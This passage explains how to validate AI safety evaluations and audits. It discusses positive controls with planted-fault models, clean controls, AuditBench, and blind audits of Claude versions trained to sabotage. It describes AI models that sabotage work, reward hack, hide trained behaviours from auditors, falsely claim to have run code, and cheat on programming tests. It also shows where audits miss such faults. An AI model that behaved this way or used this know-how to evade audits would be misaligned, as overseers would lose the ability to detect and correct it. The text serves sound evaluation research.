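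The correction treats each file as a single comparison. The better two-pass version was ahead of the one-pass version on five files and tied on three. If the two versions were equally good, either would be equally likely to come out ahead on a file where they differed, and the chance of all five differences favouring the same version would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625.

The three ties were a ceiling effect, since both versions found those defects in every run. With only five informative files, the result could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold even if all five had favoured the same version. Six files all favouring one version would have given a p-value of 0.031.

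Kwon estimates that a new experiment would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect, and that more runs on the same eight files would not help. Chance variation between runs was also large. The two-pass versions used identical first-pass prompts, but their first passes found the defect in 15 and 20 runs. Their second passes added only three and two more, all on one file.

### Clean controls

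A reviewer that rejects everything will catch every planted fault, so testers also need code without planted faults. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, used both kinds of code to test a system whose AI agents write their own data-analysis tools. Each new tool must pass automatic checks and then a review by another AI model.

Zhou planted 65 defects, including invented data, wrong formulas and tests that could not fail. The automatic checks stopped 18, and the reviewer stopped 46 of the other 47. But the reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes that had no planted defect.

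For a change that has passed the automatic checks, these rates make an approval much more informative than a rejection. An approval divides the odds that the change has a planted defect by about 20, while a rejection multiplies them by only 1.7. Readers can't work this out from the count of 64 stopped defects alone.

The false-rejection rate probably overstates how often the reviewer was wrong. Most objections to the clean changes named real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so the controls were not entirely clean. The reviewer also seems to have recognised the planted defects, since 44 of its 46 rejections named the right defect.

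Zhou tried eight models as the reviewer. Each caught from 31 to 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected from 0 to 40 of the 69 clean changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects and rejected the most clean changes. Similarly, models that refuse the most harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones. Zhou chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it caught the most defects, although it also rejected the most clean changes. Each false rejection requires another review and uses up one of the five attempts allowed for each tool.

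The defects could distinguish the weaker reviewers from the stronger ones, but they leave almost no room to measure an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. It missed only one defect, and that miss was partly chance, because it rejected the same defect in two later runs. Some of the defects may also have been easier than average for an AI reviewer, because Zhou based 11 of them on mistakes that the system's reviewer had already objected to during earlier work.

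Clean controls are more demanding when they contain harmless features that look like faults. Ahmadi Achachlouei included 14 of these decoys in the banking evaluation and tested its scoring rules on five simple programs. One was an ideal program with the correct answers, and the others each had a known weakness:

| Program | Cases judged correctly (of 6) | Faults found beyond the automated tests (of 2) | False alarms on decoys (of 14) | Unnecessary actions | False claims accepted (of 3) |
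|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats what automated tests report | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for more review every time | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Flags harmless differences | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Believes the developer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The four flawed programs had the same accuracy, well below the maximum, so a ceiling effect does not explain the tie. The accuracy measure gave them credit for faults that ordinary automated tests had already reported, and did not penalise false alarms or unnecessary work. Scoring those separately revealed each program's weakness. The author wrote both the programs and the scoring rules, and has not yet tried the evaluation on an AI agent, whose mistakes may be less consistent and harder to classify.

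## Testing a safety evaluation on models with planted faults

Developers can check a safety evaluation by running it on a model with a known fault. If the evaluation misses the fault, it would probably miss a similar one in a new model. Scientists call such a known case a positive control.

### Assay sensitivity

Drug companies often try to show that a new drug is no worse than an existing one. If patients skip their pills, or would have recovered anyway, the two drugs will look alike even if the new one does nothing. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline, says that such a trial lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to tell a treatment that works from one that works less well or not at all. One of its examples is a ceiling effect, in which patients improve so much without treatment that a drug can't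 help them further.

Finding a difference shows that a trial was sensitive enough to detect one. When a trial finds no difference, researchers need other evidence of its sensitivity. They can cite earlier trials of the same design that reliably detected the existing drug's effect, if they ran the new trial in the same way. But there may be no such record, because effective drugs for conditions such as depression often fail to beat a placebo even in good trials. More directly, researchers can test the new drug alongside a placebo and a drug known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo, the trial was sensitive.

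The guideline's advice on side effects applies to AI almost unchanged. Researchers who want to show that a drug does not cause a certain harm should usually also test a drug that does. In a safety evaluation, a model with a planted fault takes the place of the harmful drug.

Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10 of 500 test runs and a new one in 11. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 2.0 percentage points. A developer who had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to three points could report that the new model is no less safe. The developer then tests a copy of the new model trained to sabotage a tenth of real coding sessions. If the copy misbehaves in 12 of the 500 runs, the test cannot detect that kind of sabotage, and the comparison between the old and new models is no evidence about it. If the copy misbehaves in 60 runs, the comparison does provide evidence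 about that kind of sabotage.

The planted fault should be about as small as the smallest increase in misbehaviour that the developer wants to rule out. When Anthropic simulated the attack on Hugging Face, its positive control was the version of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack. That model attacked, but a model with a much weaker tendency to misbehave might have scored zero.

The guideline also warns that researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to run a careful trial than those who hope to find one, because most mistakes hide differences. A developer comparing a new model with the last one usually hopes to find no difference. Past success is also a weaker guarantee for AI evaluations than for drug trials. A scenario that exposed a fault in last year's model may miss the same fault in this year's, which may be better at recognising tests, so developers should plant the fault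 in the new model or a close relative.

### Setting up the trial

A full trial has six steps:

1. Choose a fault, and write down when the model should show it and when it should not.
2. Train models with the fault at several levels of subtlety.
3. Train matched clean models in the same way, but without the fault.
4. Confirm that each fault is present, using prompts that the evaluators will not see.
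5. Give the evaluators all the models without labels, and don't tell them how many have faults.
6. Report the detection rate at each level beside the false-alarm rate, the share of clean models that the evaluators flagged.

A fault can be subtle in several ways. It may appear only in a rare situation, the model may deny it when asked, or each instance may look like an honest mistake. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a technique that could help to produce a graded series. ("Model organism" is the usual name for a planted-fault model.) They take a weighted average of the original model's parameters and those of the planted-fault model:

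W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_fault

The fault is at full strength at q = 1 and absent at q = 0. Wang and colleagues use the technique to limit how much planting a fault damages a model's other abilities, but intermediate values of q should also give weaker versions of the fault.

The clean models need to resemble the faulty ones in everything except the planted fault. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five such pairs in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. One faulty model failed to warn users of obvious dangers, but only when its system prompt said that nobody would review its answers. Its clean partner was trained on the same prompts to always give the warning. The researchers tried ten standard attacks on each model, with 100 answers per attack. The faulty models revealed their faults no more often than the clean ones appeared to,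 so an evaluation built on those attacks would have failed its positive control.

Another method did separate all five pairs. Kane and colleagues trained each model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, updating only about 5% of the parameters. The models that already had the behaviour in hidden form learned to show it openly more quickly than the clean ones. The method works only for a behaviour the auditor already suspects, and the researchers did not estimate how often it would miss a fault or wrongly flag a clean model.

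An AI model that grades the answers needs its own controls. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) first tested its grader on reference answers. The grader scored a misaligned answer at 0 out of 100 for alignment and an aligned one at 95. It also classified none of 400 answers from the untouched model as misaligned, compared with 7%, 18% and 29% of answers from three published models with planted faults.

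Clean controls can contain real faults, as Zhou's did, so someone should also read the apparent false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor flagged supposedly clean scientific files that contained the researchers' own mistakes, such as a report of a run that no file had performed.

### A worked example

In this invented trial, evaluators examine 60 planted-fault models and 20 clean ones:

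| Type of model | Models | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fault | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Moderate fault | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Subtle fault | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All faults | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Clean | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The evaluation detected 80% of faults overall, with a 10% false alarm rate. By the likelihood ratio, passing it would divide the odds that a model has a fault by 4.5. But the evaluators flagged models with subtle faults no more often than clean models, so passing would not change the odds that a model has a subtle fault.

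The pooled rate also depends on how many models of each kind the organisers made. With the same detection rates but ten models with obvious faults and 30 with subtle ones, the pooled rate would fall to 50%. Because the trial had only ten models with subtle faults, the true detection rate for subtle faults could be as high as 45%. Organisers should make more models at the levels where they expect the evaluation to miss more faults.

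### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with planted faults for testing methods of alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

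The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models were trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it. In the milder version of this training, the models imitated conversations with the admissions edited out. The stronger version also penalised the original admissions. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods for each of 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

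An investigator agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model. After the agent had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another AI model judged that any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the results, where a higher rate means a better audit:

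| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, where the model continues raw text | about 35% |
| Text completion with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing how an answer begins, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

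Each rate comes from 896 runs but only 14 behaviours, and success varied between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and the habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64. A different set of 14 behaviours could therefore change the ranking of the tools.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for document-trained models with the milder concealment training and 22.2% for demonstration-trained models with the stronger kind, but these groups differed in both the type of training and the strength of the concealment training. Among models with the milder concealment training, the chat-only agent succeeded in 40.2% of runs on document-trained models and about 34% on demonstration-trained ones, so the type of training by itself made a fairly small difference for that agent.

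The difference was much larger for some tools. Text completion with automatic prompts found 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models with the milder concealment training, probably because those models had learned from raw text and tended to reproduce it. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer who tested an auditing tool only on document-trained models would have badly overestimated how well it worked.

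AuditBench's success rates don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none planted, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and wrong guesses aren't penalised. An agent could also succeed on some common faults by guessing flattery and self-promotion every time. Running the agent on the original Llama model and counting how often its ten guesses matched each planted behaviour would show how much of the success was luck.

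### Good tools that did not help the agent

Some tools produced useful evidence but did not help the agent find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, which is why automatic prompts made such a difference. Other tools distracted the agent. When it could read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and its success on animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. Models under the honesty treatment often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

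The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool that reads the model's internal activity found patterns related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

An evaluation can therefore fail even if each of its tools works well on its own. Developers need to test the whole procedure on models with planted faults, including the step in which a person or an AI model draws the conclusion.

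### Blind tests of Anthropic's audits

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and made two benign versions. They trained one saboteur on examples of blatant sabotage and the other two mainly on subtler examples, although those two also sabotaged openly at times. They did not train any of the saboteurs to hide their behaviour from auditors.

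Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and the researcher who normally reviews such results had two hours to judge the five unlabelled models. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The automated audit alone caught only the blatant saboteur. It correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two models, but that evidence did not show up in the overall summary or the average scores. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Catching all three is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

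The result shows why matched clean models matter. Both benign models misbehaved significantly more than the released Sonnet 4.5, apparently as a side effect of their extra training. All three saboteurs would have stood out against the released model, and the automated audit would have seemed perfect at detecting them. But the same comparison could also have falsely flagged both benign models.

Anthropic had run similar tests in 2025. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, four teams investigated a model without knowing that its training had taught it to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four found the hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, which is consistent with a true detection rate from 35% to 93%.

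### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident in ordinary training, because training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this about their own models.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method used to plant a habit in a model affects its detection. They planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in models of about a billion parameters by seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often whatever the method. Tools that read a model's internal activity still succeeded far more often with some methods than with others. The most realistic method, which mixed the habit into one stage of the model's original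 training, often made the habit harder to find. Detection rates from the usual methods therefore probably overstate how well these tools work, though results may differ for larger models.

Planting a fault can also damage a model's general abilities, which may make the fault harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined 80 released models with a hidden decision rule and found that their general chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Their written reasoning had also become easy to tell apart from the original's. Across 19 other models, one tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Developers should therefore check a planted-fault model's general abilities before using it.

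Instructed faults are easier to make than trained ones, but they behave differently. Szablewski and colleagues found that models instructed to show a habit did so in up to 12.5% of answers where it did not belong, compared with an average of 0.14% for trained models. Instructed faults, such as the extra caution that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used to test person-fit, are useful for a first check but may be easier to notice than trained ones.

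Faults that nobody planted can also serve as positive controls, once someone has found them. An earlier search found prompts that made Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable parameters on examples of each behaviour, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for the false claims and 0% for the other two. This result comes from a single model.

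Evaluators can also tune their methods to the planted-fault models they test on. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder concealment training. One of the 12, a document-trained model biased against AI regulation, is also one of their main examples of success. On that model, a tool that reads internal activity raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight. On average, the tools that use internal activity improved the agent's results on document-trained models with the milder concealment training and worsened them on models with the stronger kind. Tuning could explain part of this difference, though the stronger training may simply make faults harder to find. Evaluators can guard against tuning by setting aside some planted-fault models until their method is final.

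### What a miss proves

These objections mostly weaken the evidence from a successful test. If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, or if the evaluators have tuned their methods to them, catching them all is weak evidence that the evaluation would catch a natural fault. But missing a planted fault is then more worrying, because the evaluation failed under favourable conditions.

A miss is conclusive only about the planted fault, and only if the fault was really there, the model otherwise worked normally, and the evaluators tried more than once. If an agent misses a fault in all 16 runs, its true detection rate for that model is probably below 17%. If the same agent then finds nothing wrong with another model, that is very weak evidence that the other model lacks the fault.

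An audit that detects planted faults can still miss faults of a different kind. Anthropic's audit detected the planted saboteurs in January 2026 but missed Mythos 5's recklessness a few months later. Anthropic says that finding the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging". Mythos 5 could also serve as a positive control, since any revised audit should be able to distinguish it from Opus 4.8.
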